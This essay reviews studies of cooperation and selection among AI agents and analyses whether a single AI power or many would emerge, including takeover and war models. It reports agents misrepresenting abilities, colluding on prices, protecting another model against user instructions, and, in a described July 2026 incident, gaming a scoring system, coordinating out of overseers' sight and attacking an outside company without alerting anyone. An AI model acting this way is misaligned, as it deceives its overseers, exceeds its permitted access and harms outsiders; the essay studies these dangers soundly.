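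A population's habits depend heavily on the model its agents use. In *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society* (2025), models facing a social dilemma fell into two types, egoists and altruists, and stayed that way however the researchers varied the prompt. *Not a Monolith* (2026) reports that models from different Chinese laboratories settle into different patterns of cooperation. Even a norm that agents choose together can reflect their training. The agents in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) proposed norms in ordinary language and voted on them, but the model's built-in biases partly determined whether norms that benefited the group emerged.

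Trained habits can also differ from what selection would favour. The models in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) cooperated more as the stakes rose, whereas in a standard evolutionary model higher stakes help defectors take over. The comparison is only descriptive, because the experiment did not select among the models.

### What happened when researchers added selection

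*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which selection could work without any scheming by the agents. Twenty agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered arithmetic problems for 25 rounds. They differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions that a model reads before each task. Each agent started with 1,000 units and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. One market fined agents 500 units for each wrong answer. The other did not fine mistakes but charged agents one unit for every token (a word or part of a word) they wrote. When an agent went bankrupt, a new one replaced it, using a rewritten copy of a successful agent's prompt. The agents did not know the rules and got no feedback.

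Over ten runs of each market, accuracy rose from 37 to 94 per cent in the market that fined mistakes and fell from 37 to 10 per cent in the market that charged for tokens. The second market did not reward wrong answers, but the model needs to write out its working to multiply large numbers correctly, so the charge in effect penalised accuracy. At the start, the average agent there used 309 tokens a round, which meant a loss of 209 units and bankruptcy in the fifth round. In eight of the ten runs, the whole final population descended from a single original agent.

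The researchers also ran a version with no payments, in which they removed two agents at random each round. Accuracy rose from 38 to 67 per cent, which might be due to chance or to the way the model rewrites prompts. Either way, selection rather than random rewriting produced the collapse to 10 per cent, as Hendrycks would expect.

This collapse would harm customers, whom the experiment did not include. Real customers who got wrong answers nine times out of ten would presumably complain or leave, and the market with fines shows how well selection can work when somebody checks. This supports Boudry and Friederich's comparison with domestication for visible mistakes, but it is less reassuring about harms that the buyer can't see or that fall on someone else. Pilgrim and colleagues mention two experiments involving such harms. Ying and colleagues (2026) found that agents bidding for contracts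 learned to misrepresent their abilities and won more work by doing so, and Tian (2026) found that AI agents could collude on prices.

Selection can also favour an agent that harms itself, if it harms others more. In the game with the common pool, Qwen3-235B usually paid 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the last. If it plays this way with five others that pay 2 every time, the pool reaches 118, one payment short of its target. At 90 per cent risk, Qwen can then expect 2.2 units and each of the others 2.0, so it still comes out ahead, although all six would have had 20 if it had paid once more.

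Huynh and colleagues used the payoffs from their games to calculate which model would spread if agents tended to copy whoever earned more. In a population of six, where everyone plays in the same group, Qwen did best. At 90 per cent risk, groups selected by this process would reach the target 47 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent if the models were picked at random. In a population of thirty, agents can also copy players in more successful groups. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which almost always contributes exactly its share, then did best at moderate and high risk. It overtook Qwen once the population reached only seven or eight. If the same holds for more capable AIs, a world with very few powers may give each of them a special reason to damage the others, because how much a power has matters less than whether it has fallen behind its rivals.

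However, a large population is no help if everybody in it shares the same resource. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) simulated 512 users who each chose one of three models and told it to act either selfishly or for the collective good. The models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini, wrote strategies to match these instructions and turned them into code. The strategies played 20-round games in groups of 4 or 64, and users tended to copy the choices of others who had earned more. The results below come from the end of 100 runs of 2,000 generations each. Welfare ranges from 0 per cent, the worst a group can do in the game, to 100 per cent, the best.

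| Game | Users choosing "collective", groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Users choosing "collective", groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paying for a public good | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Preventing a disaster | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Sharing a resource that regrows | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

Much of the difference comes from the arithmetic of the games. In the first game, the group shares out twice what its members contribute, so a member of a group of four gets back half of each unit they contribute, while a member of a group of 64 gets back about 3 per cent. Small groups also differ more from each other. If half of all users choose the collective setting, one in sixteen groups of four will consist entirely of such users by chance, and their success will attract imitators. A group of 64 will almost never consist entirely of such users. This fits Nowak's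 rule that contests between groups favour cooperation when the groups are small and numerous.

In this simulation, the users' instructions set the agents' norms, and selection acted on the users' choices. The simulation gives some support to the fear that people would choose ruthless AIs if those AIs earned more. But the agents were anonymous and could not communicate, so they could not build a reputation or agree on rules. Willis and colleagues suggest that large groups of AIs would need such institutions.

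Cooperation can survive selection in populations of AI agents. In *Group Selection Promotes Prosocial Prompts in Populations of LLM Agents* (Celiktemel, Eichhorn and colleagues, 2026, as cited by Huynh and colleagues), prompts evolved towards defection when individuals competed but stayed cooperative when groups competed. In *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM Societies*, 50 GPT-4o agents played the repeated prisoner's dilemma for 100 generations. Cooperation persisted in every network and language tested, though it was more stable in some than in others.

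*Why Are We Moral?* (2025) gave agents different moral dispositions and placed them in a simulated society of prehistoric hunter-gatherers. Across 20 runs, agents who cared about everyone and agents who returned favours had the most stable success, and selfish agents did badly. This is encouraging, but the language models that generated the characters' behaviour may have reproduced a pattern from their training data, which includes many stories in which selfish people end badly.

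### Favouring one's own side

None of the selection experiments had a human population that the agents could treat well or badly. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) came closer in *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*. They put 64 agents into two arbitrary groups and had them divide points between pairs of recipients, so that more for one meant less for the other. Agents consistently favoured their own group, as people do in similar experiments. The favouritism disappeared when the researchers told them the other group was entirely human.

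Wang and colleagues suggest that models pick up group bias from human writing but have also learned a norm of treating humans fairly, which limits the bias. If so, this is the kind of inherited norm that could protect people among AIs. But the bias could return when agents were unsure whether they were dealing with a human. This is a serious weakness because, in an economy run by AIs, many people would deal with other people's AIs only through their own AI.

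Agents can also stay loyal to a group after they no longer have a reason to. In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026), eight agents were split arbitrarily into two groups and played ten rounds. They did not leave on their own initiative to join a richer group, even when moving was free, but many agents running weaker models moved if the richer group invited them.

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* found that all eight models it tested would act against a user's instructions in order to protect another model, though nobody had asked them to protect it. The researchers told Fortune (2026) that the cause might be a general reluctance to harm other agents or "something resembling AI solidarity". The first explanation would be much better news for humans, because that reluctance could extend to them. An earlier study by Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), cited in *LLMs Trust Their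 Own* (2026), found a milder favouritism towards AIs, in which language models preferred messages written by language models to those written by people.

### The July 2026 incident

The most striking cooperation among AIs so far arose unplanned in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing the computer-security skills of tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work alone. Some of them found a way to communicate. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files over the following days, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research.

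Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test. They worked together on ways to make the automatic scoring system pass their work anyway, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how that system worked.

Within the group, the agents cooperated impressively. They divided up the work, shared what they learned, and developed signals for objecting to a plan or asking others to wait. Some took risks that would probably make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the rest, although other agents had sometimes pressured them heavily to do it. The agents also had conflicts and duplicated a good deal of work. Still, a group of humans that started without a leader might have been proud to cooperate this well.

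METR found that the agents recognised the attack on the company as unethical and outside their task, but joined because it would help the group's research and because they were generally inclined to help their "peers". Of the 533 agents that had been in contact with the group for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 per cent soon took part. Platformer notes that METR's search found only three to six cases in which an agent briefly considered alerting a human to misconduct, and none in which one did.

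So AIs can be generous to each other while harming outsiders, even when they know a norm against it. The agents had inherited enough human morality to describe the attack correctly, but that knowledge had little effect once the attack was useful to their group. This is a problem for any plan that relies only on AIs having learned human values from text. The result also matters for the hope that competition will produce cooperative AIs, because the agents' willingness to make sacrifices for their group made the attack easier to organise.

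The incident is much weaker evidence about how independent rivals would behave. Redwood Research estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for only about 5 per cent of the activity, and nearly all the rest came from a single internal model, so the agents were mostly copies of each other. They also had little to compete for, since a trick one agent used to fool the scoring system could help hundreds of others.

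AIs belonging to rival companies would have more reason to distrust each other, and one of them might have gained by reporting the others. They might also have found a common interest in attacking a third party, as rival states sometimes do. The incident can't show which is more likely. It also doesn't show that harmful cooperation spreads under competition, because no agents reproduced as a result of their success. METR's investigation did not cover how training had produced the behaviour. The investigators also had to leave much of the reading to AI tools they describe as often unreliable.

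### What remains untested

In the experiments with selection described here, competition changed the agents' prompts or strategies, or which model was used, but not how the models were trained. A new agent with a selfish prompt still had the same underlying model as its predecessors, including any decency that model had learned. The experiments therefore can't show whether competition would wear down trained norms over many generations of AIs. The nearest evidence is a study by El and Zou (2025), which Pilgrim and colleagues cite. Agents trained further to win an audience's approval in a competitive setting also behaved more harmfully, but the study involved a single episode of training rather than many generations of AIs building their successors.

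Nobody appears to have tested AIs with large and lasting differences in power, or AIs that own property and stand to lose it. Researchers also haven't tested whether sincerity survives over many generations when AIs can inspect each other's code. Experiments on agents that humans can switch off can't show how an AI would behave if it had no rivals and nobody could correct it, so this research adds almost nothing to the case for or against a singleton.

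The most useful experiment not yet run would put AIs from competing developers, with real conflicts of interest, alongside weak outsiders who can be robbed but can't retaliate. It would run for many generations, with the successful AIs training the next ones, to see whether they developed a norm against robbing the outsiders or lost one they had started with. It would need a comparison group without selection, as in the arithmetic market, and some outsiders would have to look useless to the AIs from the start.

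## Whether many powers would stay many, and the arrangements in between

Retaliation, reputation and alliances can restrain AIs only while there are several of them. A secure singleton might last for ever, but a multipolar world could end in any year. If there were a 1 per cent chance each year that one power would take over, there would be an even chance of a takeover within 69 years. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, a multipolar world would have to keep the yearly risk below about seven in ten million.

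Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. He points to the long trend from hunter-gatherer bands to chiefdoms, city-states, nations and international organisations. He says better surveillance could continue this trend, while cryptography could make centralised control harder. But empires have also broken up, which is largely why the United Nations has grown from 51 members in 1945 to 193 now.

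If many powers are bound to become one, the choice is between a singleton that forms early, around whichever developer gets ahead, and one that emerges later from a contest. Waiting would give people more chances to learn how to align AIs, because a mistake with one AI among many need not be final. It would also give competition more time to weaken the AIs' norms, and the contest might end in war. The yearly risk might fall with time, though, because powers that had settled in different star systems might be safe from each other. The first few decades could therefore be the most dangerous.

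### What a leader needs in order to win

To take over, a leader needs a decisive strategic advantage over all its rivals combined. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* argues that several groups are unlikely to hold such an advantage one after another, because whoever had it would use it to entrench their influence. That is plausible but not certain. The United States had the only atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949 and did not use them to stop the Soviet Union from building its own, although it had too few to be sure of winning a war.

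How much a lead is worth depends on the returns to self-improvement. Suppose a rival follows the same path as the leader, three months behind. If capability doubles every four months, the leader will always be about 1.7 times as capable as the rival. If it doubles every week, the same three months make the leader about 8,000 times as capable.

With diminishing returns, the advantage fades. If capability grows only with the square of time, the leader is four times as capable after six months but only 5 per cent ahead after ten years. With increasing returns, the advantage widens. If each doubling takes half as long as the one before, the leader is four times as capable a month before the formula reaches infinity, and fourteen times as capable a week before. (Physical limits would of course intervene.)

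The length of each cycle matters just as much. An AI that has to spend months training its successor, or wait for new chips and power stations, can't complete many cycles in a three-month lead. Improving the software around a model could be much faster, but the easy gains might run out sooner.

In *The Polarity Problem*, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein combine the leader's head start with the speed of attack and defence. They define an attack as anything that permanently disables a rival with no defence ready. Let *A* be the time an AI needs to prepare an attack, *D* the time it needs to prepare a defence, and *L* the time by which the second AI lags behind the first. The leader can eliminate its rival if

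*A* < *D* + *L*.

Either a lag longer than the attack time or a defence that takes longer than an attack is enough to produce a single winner. With a lag of about 60 days, an attack time of 6 days and a defence time of 3 days, a single winner is practically certain. With a lag of 15 days, an attack time of 30 days and a defence time of 3 days, the chance of a single winner is about 0.3 per cent.

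The time an AI takes to become capable of attack or defence doesn't appear in the formula, because the model assumes it is the same for both. Bostrom had argued that changes in the pace of progress during this time matter. If progress is slow for nine months and then very fast for three, a project six months ahead becomes superintelligent before its rival reaches the fast stage. The simple model leaves this out because it assumes that an attack's success depends only on timing, however much stronger one side is.

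The balance of attack and defence can depend on how much both sides invest. If a computer system has a hundred flaws and attacker and defender can each find only one, the attack fails only if they find the same one. If each can find all hundred, the defender can repair them all. But the repairs also have to reach users in time. Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, reported in October 2026 (*Open-weight models*) that a freely downloadable model had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes, at a cost of about $1,000 per attack.

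An AI that could win might still decide not to attack. Suppose it values victory at 100, peace at 60 and a failed attack at 50. Attacking is worthwhile if the chance of success is above 20 per cent. If rivals would punish failure severely enough to reduce the value of a failed attack to zero, the chance would have to be above 60 per cent. An AI with a 90 per cent chance of beating any single rival would still attack if it faced only one. If it had to beat ten, and the chances were independent, its chance of success would be about 35 per cent, so it would not attack.

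Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore recommend making failed attacks worse for the attacker and keeping AIs uncertain about whether they are in the lead, since an AI that might be behind has more reason to spend its time on defence. They want many powers to survive mainly because a minority of aligned AIs could protect humans. They add that even if few AIs were aligned, humans might have some influence as members of a coalition, as small states do. More projects would shorten the leader's head start, but they admit that this would make it harder for humanity to decide not to build power-seeking AIs at all.

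A short head start also leaves a developer less time to check whether its AI is safe. A developer that is six months ahead can spend three months checking and still be first, but one that is three weeks ahead would lose its lead. Defences that stop a badly aligned AI from disabling its rivals also stop a well-aligned AI from disabling a dangerous one.

### How far ahead the leaders are now

Epoch AI combines many tests of AI models into a single index, which GPT-4 led for 352 days from its release in March 2023. Seventeen other models took the lead between February 2024 and June 2026, and the median time at the top was about seven weeks. Some took the lead by margins too small to be statistically meaningful.

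The lead passed from company to company less often than these figures suggest. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days in late 2024, and OpenAI's o1 then led for another 98, so the company was ahead for more than six months. The index also can't show how far ahead a company's unreleased models are.

The leading AI models are only months ahead of their followers. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. It has also found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to fourteen months.

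The newer figures are for particular skills. Epoch estimated in September that open-weight models lagged by about seven months on a test of visual and spatial reasoning, and in October that they lagged by six to seven months in computer security. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had earlier put the lag in security at four to seven months, down from six to ten, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. The tests differ, so these figures don't show that the gap has started to widen again.

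AISI points out that the lag gives defenders time to prepare before others can use the same capabilities without safeguards. It also describes the risk of misuse from open-weight release as irreversible. This makes it harder for a leader to eliminate every competitor, and equally hard for a coalition or treaty to remove a dangerous model.

Leads of this size do not suggest that any developer is about to dominate the rest. But in Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, the outcome depends on how the lead compares with the time an attack takes. A leader seven weeks ahead would win if it could permanently disable its rivals within seven weeks, however quickly they could build defences. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July attacked one company. Permanently disabling every advanced AI project in several countries is a far larger task and would probably still take much longer than seven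 weeks, but the time needed could fall before the leads change.

### Coalitions and what breaks them

Suppose one AI controls 20 per cent of the world's resources and sixteen others control 5 per cent each. The leader could defeat any one of them, but together they have four times its resources. They also have a strong reason to help its first victim, because any of them could be next.

The coalition has to act while it is still stronger than the leader. If the ratio of the leader's resources to everyone else's rose by 10 per cent a year, the leader would overtake all the others combined after fourteen to fifteen years. If the ratio doubled every year, it would take two years. Large human organisations often lose the advantages of size because officials pursue their own interests and information is passed on poorly. An AI made up of loyal copies that communicate almost instantly might avoid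 these problems, so its growth could compound for much longer.

Coalitions can also fail even when everyone sees the danger. In ancient China, six states repeatedly formed and abandoned alliances against their rival Qin, partly because Qin made separate deals with members. Qin conquered all six between 230 and 221 BC. European states did better against Napoleon, but they needed several coalitions and more than a decade of war. AIs could negotiate faster than these states did, and perhaps make promises they could not break. But they could also hide their strength until it was too late for anyone to respond.

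Merging also threatens the balance. Suppose five AIs each control a fifth of the world. Any three could merge, conquer the other two and have a third each. If the war destroyed a fraction *d* of everything, each would end up with (1 − *d*)/3, which is more than a fifth as long as *d* is below 40 per cent. The two excluded AIs could try to break up the plan by offering one of the three a better deal, and the others could then make a counter-offer. This bidding can upset any division, because some majority can always do better for itself. If merging is irreversible, the bidding stops when one majority completes its merger, and the world has a singleton.

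Space settlement could determine whether one power dominates or many persist, even without a war on Earth. If defenders in space have a large advantage, whoever settles a star system first will probably keep it. A power that prevented its rivals from launching probes for long enough could therefore take most of the reachable universe, even if those rivals survived on Earth. But if several powers settled distant systems, the same advantage would make it very hard for any of them to conquer the rest.

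### What a contest would destroy

War between AIs would waste resources that they could have divided peacefully. Suppose a leader and a weaker rival are competing for resources worth 100, the leader would win a war 70 per cent of the time, and the war would destroy 20 of that 100. On average, the leader would get 56 from fighting and the rival 24. Both would prefer any peaceful division that gave the leader between 56 and 76.

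As Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein explain, the political scientist James Fearon identified two reasons why rational powers may still fight. They may have private information about their strength and a reason to exaggerate it, or they may be unable to trust each other to keep a bargain. To illustrate the second reason, suppose that the leader's chance of winning in the example will rise to 90 per cent next year. The leader could then threaten a war from which the rival can expect only 8. The rival has little reason to trust a promise of 30 for ever if the leader can break it in a year, so the rival may prefer to fight now.

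Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think both problems would arise between AIs unless the AIs' makers had built them to tell the truth and keep bargains. They accept that large gains from trade might give a leader enough reason to keep its word. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein argues that the same problems are especially likely between AIs and humans, partly because AIs' capabilities are hard to measure and their workings are hard to interpret.

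An arms race can make war attractive even when both sides know each other's strength. Suppose the leader holds 70 units of resources and its rival 30, but each has to devote 30 per cent of its resources to weapons indefinitely. They keep 49 and 21. Both could expect more from a war, 56 and 24, because the winner would no longer need to arm itself. This suggests that an uneasy balance among immortal AIs could be less stable than it looks, since a permanent arms race would use up more of their resources than a single war.

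In a war between AIs, the amount of destruction could matter more for human survival than who won. AIs can keep copies of themselves in safe places, but humans need air, food and a narrow range of temperatures. A war that destroyed a fifth of the AIs' resources could kill nearly all humans. A well-aligned power that fought such a war to prevent a worse ruler might have few humans left to protect.

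### A treaty with an AI to enforce it

If rivals could not trust each other's promises, they might build an enforcer they both trusted. In AI 2027, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, American and Chinese AIs jointly design an AI called Consensus-1. Its overriding task is to enforce a treaty between the two countries, whatever anyone later orders it to do.

Such an AI could solve the problem in the war example by fixing the leader's share at 66 and the rival's at 34, and keeping them there even after the leader had become strong enough to win 90 per cent of the time. A treaty could also stop an arms race, divide up space before anyone raced for it, and limit the advantage of AIs that pursued only growth. The two sides would then have the main benefits of a singleton without either having to live under the other's values.

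Much would depend on who designed the enforcer. If humans could not understand its design, they would have to rely on the AIs that produced it. In one ending of AI 2027, the AIs on both sides are misaligned and use the treaty as cover for a bargain with each other, and humanity dies. In the other, the American AI is loyal, but the Chinese one betrays its own government during the negotiations. Each side would need to check the design using people and AIs that had no part in making it.

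The treaty might also be unfair even if nobody betrayed it. Each party would insist on at least what it could expect from a war, so those unable to fight would get only what the others chose to give them. In the scenario, most countries had no part in the negotiations. An enforcer that nobody could overrule would enforce any mistakes in the treaty, unless the treaty included a way to amend it. By Bostrom's definition, such an enforcer would in effect be a singleton, although several powers would have written its instructions.

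### An authority that only keeps the peace

Giving the authority less to do can limit the damage from mistakes. Bostrom's almost undetectable machine, for example, would do little more than guarantee security. It could forbid attacks and certain weapons while leaving each society to choose its own laws, religion and economy. If one society turned out badly, people could still leave it or learn from its neighbours, as long as the authority protected their right to do so.

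This arrangement would prevent war without requiring anyone to know what the best future looks like, but peaceful competition could still weaken good norms, because AIs that gave up some growth to help others would fall behind those that did not. The authority could tax the fastest-growing AIs, but it would then have to decide which ways of life deserved support, and would no longer be minimal.

Even keeping the peace might require a lot of intrusion. If a small laboratory could build a weapon capable of killing millions, the authority might have to inspect every laboratory and every powerful computer. An authority able to stop all attacks would also be strong enough to impose almost anything else, so its restraint would depend on its values, as with any other singleton. Designers might find it easier to specify "prevent these weapons" than "make the world good", but they would still have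 to ensure that the machine didn't prevent weapons by stopping people from doing almost anything.

### A moral code that enforces itself

Powers could also coordinate without a central enforcer by adopting a moral code like the one Bostrom describes, whose followers favour one another. This would work only if the followers could monitor and enforce compliance.

Suppose an agent gives up *c* by following the code, and would gain extra benefits worth *b* from doing so if everyone else followed it too. If a fraction *x* of agents follow the code, joining is worthwhile when *bx* is greater than *c*, that is, when *x* is greater than *c*/*b*. If *b* is four times *c*, the code will spread to everyone once more than a quarter of agents have adopted it, but it will shrink if fewer have. Its early followers therefore need some other reason to follow it, such as conviction or training. If developers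 trained more than a quarter of all AIs to follow the code, the others might adopt it out of self-interest.

Of the three arrangements, this one best avoids a bad central ruler, because it has no office to seize or single machine to corrupt. It could also keep much of a singleton's ability to coordinate if the code included rules for dealing with arms races, newcomers and unclaimed territory.

But the formula works whatever the code requires, even if the code treats humans as property. Two rival codes could also divide the world, each with enough followers to keep them from leaving, and prepare for war. A very powerful AI that could make nearly everything it needed might gain so little from the followers that *c*/*b* was greater than 1 for it. It would then stay outside however many others joined, and they would need force to restrain it.

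### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Current diplomacy is far from any of these arrangements. In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also agreed to set up a channel to warn each other of serious AI incidents.

On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he also said they would keep competing, and President Trump had earlier said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds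 Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements left unclear who would staff the channel and what would happen after an alert. Trump and Xi Jinping were due to meet in Shenzhen that week, with another meeting expected in Miami in December.

The channel could still help prevent a war that neither side wants, for instance if one country's AI accidentally shut down a hospital in the other and that country's government suspected an attack. But in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo says both governments would first have to make their companies report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to pass on. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks September's limited results may already be close to the most the relationship allows. China is close enough to the US in AI to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks on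 cooperation.

The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and signed their first agreement to limit long-range nuclear missiles nine years later. By then each had enough missiles to destroy the other, and neither expected to gain a decisive advantage by waiting. At the recent pace, the leading AI model would change more than sixty times in nine years.

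## Putting numbers on the comparison

Nobody knows how good a singleton's values would be, or how much of its resources a multipolar world would keep for good ends. Arithmetic can show which answers to these questions favour which world, and which disagreements don't affect the comparison, but it can't settle them. The inputs here are illustrative, except where they come from a source.

### The break-even point

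Let *p* be the probability that a singleton is good, and *s* the share of resources that a multipolar world devotes to good ends in the long run. Suppose that a good singleton devotes all the resources within reach to good ends and a bad one devotes none. As in Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, extinction counts as 0 and the best feasible future as 1. If value is proportional to the resources devoted to good ends, the singleton has an expected value of *p* and the multipolar world has a value of *s*, so the singleton is better when *p* is greater than *s*. For example, a 30 per cent chance of a good singleton is worth three times as much as a multipolar world that is certain to devote a tenth of its resources to good ends.

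If the singleton is an AI that seized power, *p* should be the chance that an AI is good given that it seized power. Suppose that half of all advanced AIs have good aims, and that 5 per cent of these would seize supreme power if they could, as would half of the others. Out of 1,000 AIs with the opportunity, 25 good ones and 250 bad ones would seize power, so *p* would be about 9 per cent rather than 50 per cent.

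In a rough research note, *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Davidson (2025) expects future AIs to live up to human moral standards better than a randomly selected person would. But Davidson also points out that a takeover by an AI would suggest that its makers' alignment techniques had failed completely, and that a takeover by a human would be evidence against that person's morals. Neither inference would apply to a singleton that governments negotiated, because nobody would have had to seize power.

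Both *p* and *s* also have to allow for the chance that nobody survives. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) describes governments deciding whether to form a strong world government, which would cut the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century from 1 per cent to zero but permanently make the future 5 per cent less valuable. The future is worth 0.99 on average without the world government and 0.95 with it, so the governments should not form one. If the risk were 10 per cent, the future without a world government would be worth 0.90, so they should form one.

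### How value depends on resources

Value may not be proportional to resources. If it equals the square root of the share that goes to good ends, a tenth of the resources is worth about 0.32, and *p* has to exceed that for the singleton to be better. If a good future needs at least half of all resources, a tenth is worth nothing, and a singleton with any chance of being good is better. If 1 per cent is enough for the best possible future, no singleton can be better than a multipolar world that puts 1 per cent towards good ends. The table gives the value of *p* above which the singleton is better.

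| How value depends on the share | *s* = 0.01 | *s* = 0.1 | *s* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to it | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Its square root | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.77 |
| Nothing below half, full value from half upwards | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Full value from 1 per cent upwards | 1 | 1 | 1 |

When *s* is uncertain, one has to average the values rather than the shares. If a multipolar world is equally likely to have 19 per cent or 1 per cent going to good ends, the average share is 10 per cent. Under the square root, its expected value is about 0.27, compared with 0.32 for a certain share of 10 per cent.

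The choice between these rows is a moral question. Forethought estimates that our descendants could affect about 20 billion galaxies. If value is proportional to resources, a perfect civilisation that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of the value that was possible. Many people would find this absurd and say that a free, happy and peaceful society in our own solar system already has most of the value anyone could reasonably want, in which case a tiny *s* may be enough.

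*No Easy Eutopia* argues that most theories that put a ceiling on value are more demanding than they look. If the ceiling applies to the whole universe, and the universe contains a vast number of alien civilisations, humanity can change the total only slightly. Even a curve that flattens out is almost straight over so small a change, so the value humanity adds is still roughly proportional to its resources.

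If the ceiling applies only to what humanity adds, the result depends on whether the bad is subtracted from the good before or after applying the curve. Suppose 10 per cent of resources go to good ends and 1 per cent to creating suffering. Subtracting first leaves 9 per cent, whose square root is 0.30. Taking the square root of each first gives 0.32 − 0.10 = 0.22. Someone who counts good and bad separately therefore has more reason to worry about a world with many powers, because just one of them could greatly lower the total by doing something terrible with a small part of its territory.

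### Outcomes worse than extinction

So far, a bad singleton has been no worse than an empty universe. Now suppose that some futures are *B* times as bad as the best future is good, and that a singleton leads to one with probability *h* and a multipolar world with probability *k*. The singleton is then worth *p* − *hB* and the multipolar world *s* − *kB*, if value is otherwise proportional to resources. The singleton is better when

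*p* − *s* > (*h* − *k*)*B*.

The next table uses *p* = 0.3, *s* = 0.1, *h* = 2 per cent and *k* = 0.5 per cent.

| *B* | Singleton | Multipolar world |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.095 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 20 | −0.10 | 0.00 |
| 100 | −1.70 | −0.40 |

The ranking reverses when *B* passes about 13. When *B* is 100, extinction would be better than either world. If the two probabilities were swapped, the singleton would be better however large *B* was.

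It is hard to say which of *h* and *k* is larger. A singleton could have a sadistic ruler whom nobody could remove. In a multipolar world, the main danger may be extortion by callous agents. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) warns that such threats, if carried out, could destroy most of the value of a world where agents bargain, or make it worse than extinction. Successful threats would also reduce *s*, because good agents could lose most of what they own.

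Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* (risks of suffering on a vast scale) says that the worst of these outcomes seem much less likely than human extinction. That is reassuring if *B* is 10, but not if it is astronomical. *Beyond Existential Risk* considers a theory on which there is a limit to how good an outcome can be, which one happy solar system would nearly reach, but no limit to how bad it can be. Roughly 10<sup>22</sup> star systems are within reach, so *B* could be more than 10<sup>22</sup>, and even a one in 10<sup>22</sup> chance of the worst outcome would make humanity's survival bad on average. For someone who accepts this theory, *p* and *s* hardly matter, and the choice depends on whether *h* or *k* is larger.

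*No Easy Eutopia* compares a safe option with a gamble to show how large such differences can be. The safe option gives a 90 per cent chance of a pleasant, limited utopia, a 5 per cent chance of the best feasible future and a 5 per cent chance of extinction. The gamble gives a 70 per cent chance of the best future, a 20 per cent chance of extinction and a 10 per cent chance of dystopia. Relying on one ruling AI could be a gamble of this kind.

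If value is proportional to resources, the limited utopia is worth almost nothing, so the gamble is worth about 0.6 and the safe option about 0.05 (taking the dystopia to be as bad as the best future is good). If value has a ceiling and the limited utopia is worth 0.8, the safe option is worth 0.77 and the gamble 0.6. If the dystopia is also 10,000 times as bad as the best future is good, the gamble is worth about −1,000. Someone unsure which theory is right has to weigh them against each other, and Forethought finds that different reasonable ways of doing this favour different options.

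### Moral trade

Trade can make the long-run share *s* much larger than the share good agents start with. In moral trade, parties with different moral views each give up what matters less to them for what matters more. Suppose good agents own a tenth of everything, and the owners of the rest care only about the Milky Way. The good agents can trade their part of the Milky Way for the others' distant galaxies. Almost all resources are in distant galaxies, so *s* rises from 0.1 to nearly 1, and the others lose nothing they wanted.

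This works because the two sides want different things. *Convergence and Compromise* also mentions parties who can share the same resources. If one values bliss and another values wisdom, they could create a society of people who are both blissful and wise. But two groups that each want to fill the universe with temples to their own god have very little to offer each other, even though their values look similar. If the good agents' neighbours want distant galaxies for their own purposes, *s* may stay close to 0.1.

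A different kind of trade can help even then, if people also have some aims in common. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) imagines a million people who each own a galaxy. Each can fill it with simulations of himself, which nobody else values, or with happy civilisations, which everyone values a thousandth as much as simulations of himself. Acting alone, everybody chooses the simulations. But if all million agree to create happy civilisations, each person gets a million galaxies of them, which he values a thousand times as much as his own galaxy of simulations. The agreement is worthwhile whenever the number of participants is greater than the ratio between the two values.

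The essay also works through an example of a world with $100 trillion to spend, where people want ordinary comforts, private projects such as self-simulations, and a shared good that they value only very slightly.

| Who decides | Comforts | Private projects | Shared good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | $400 | almost all | $0 |
| 10 billion people, acting separately | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
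| 10 billion people, acting together | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

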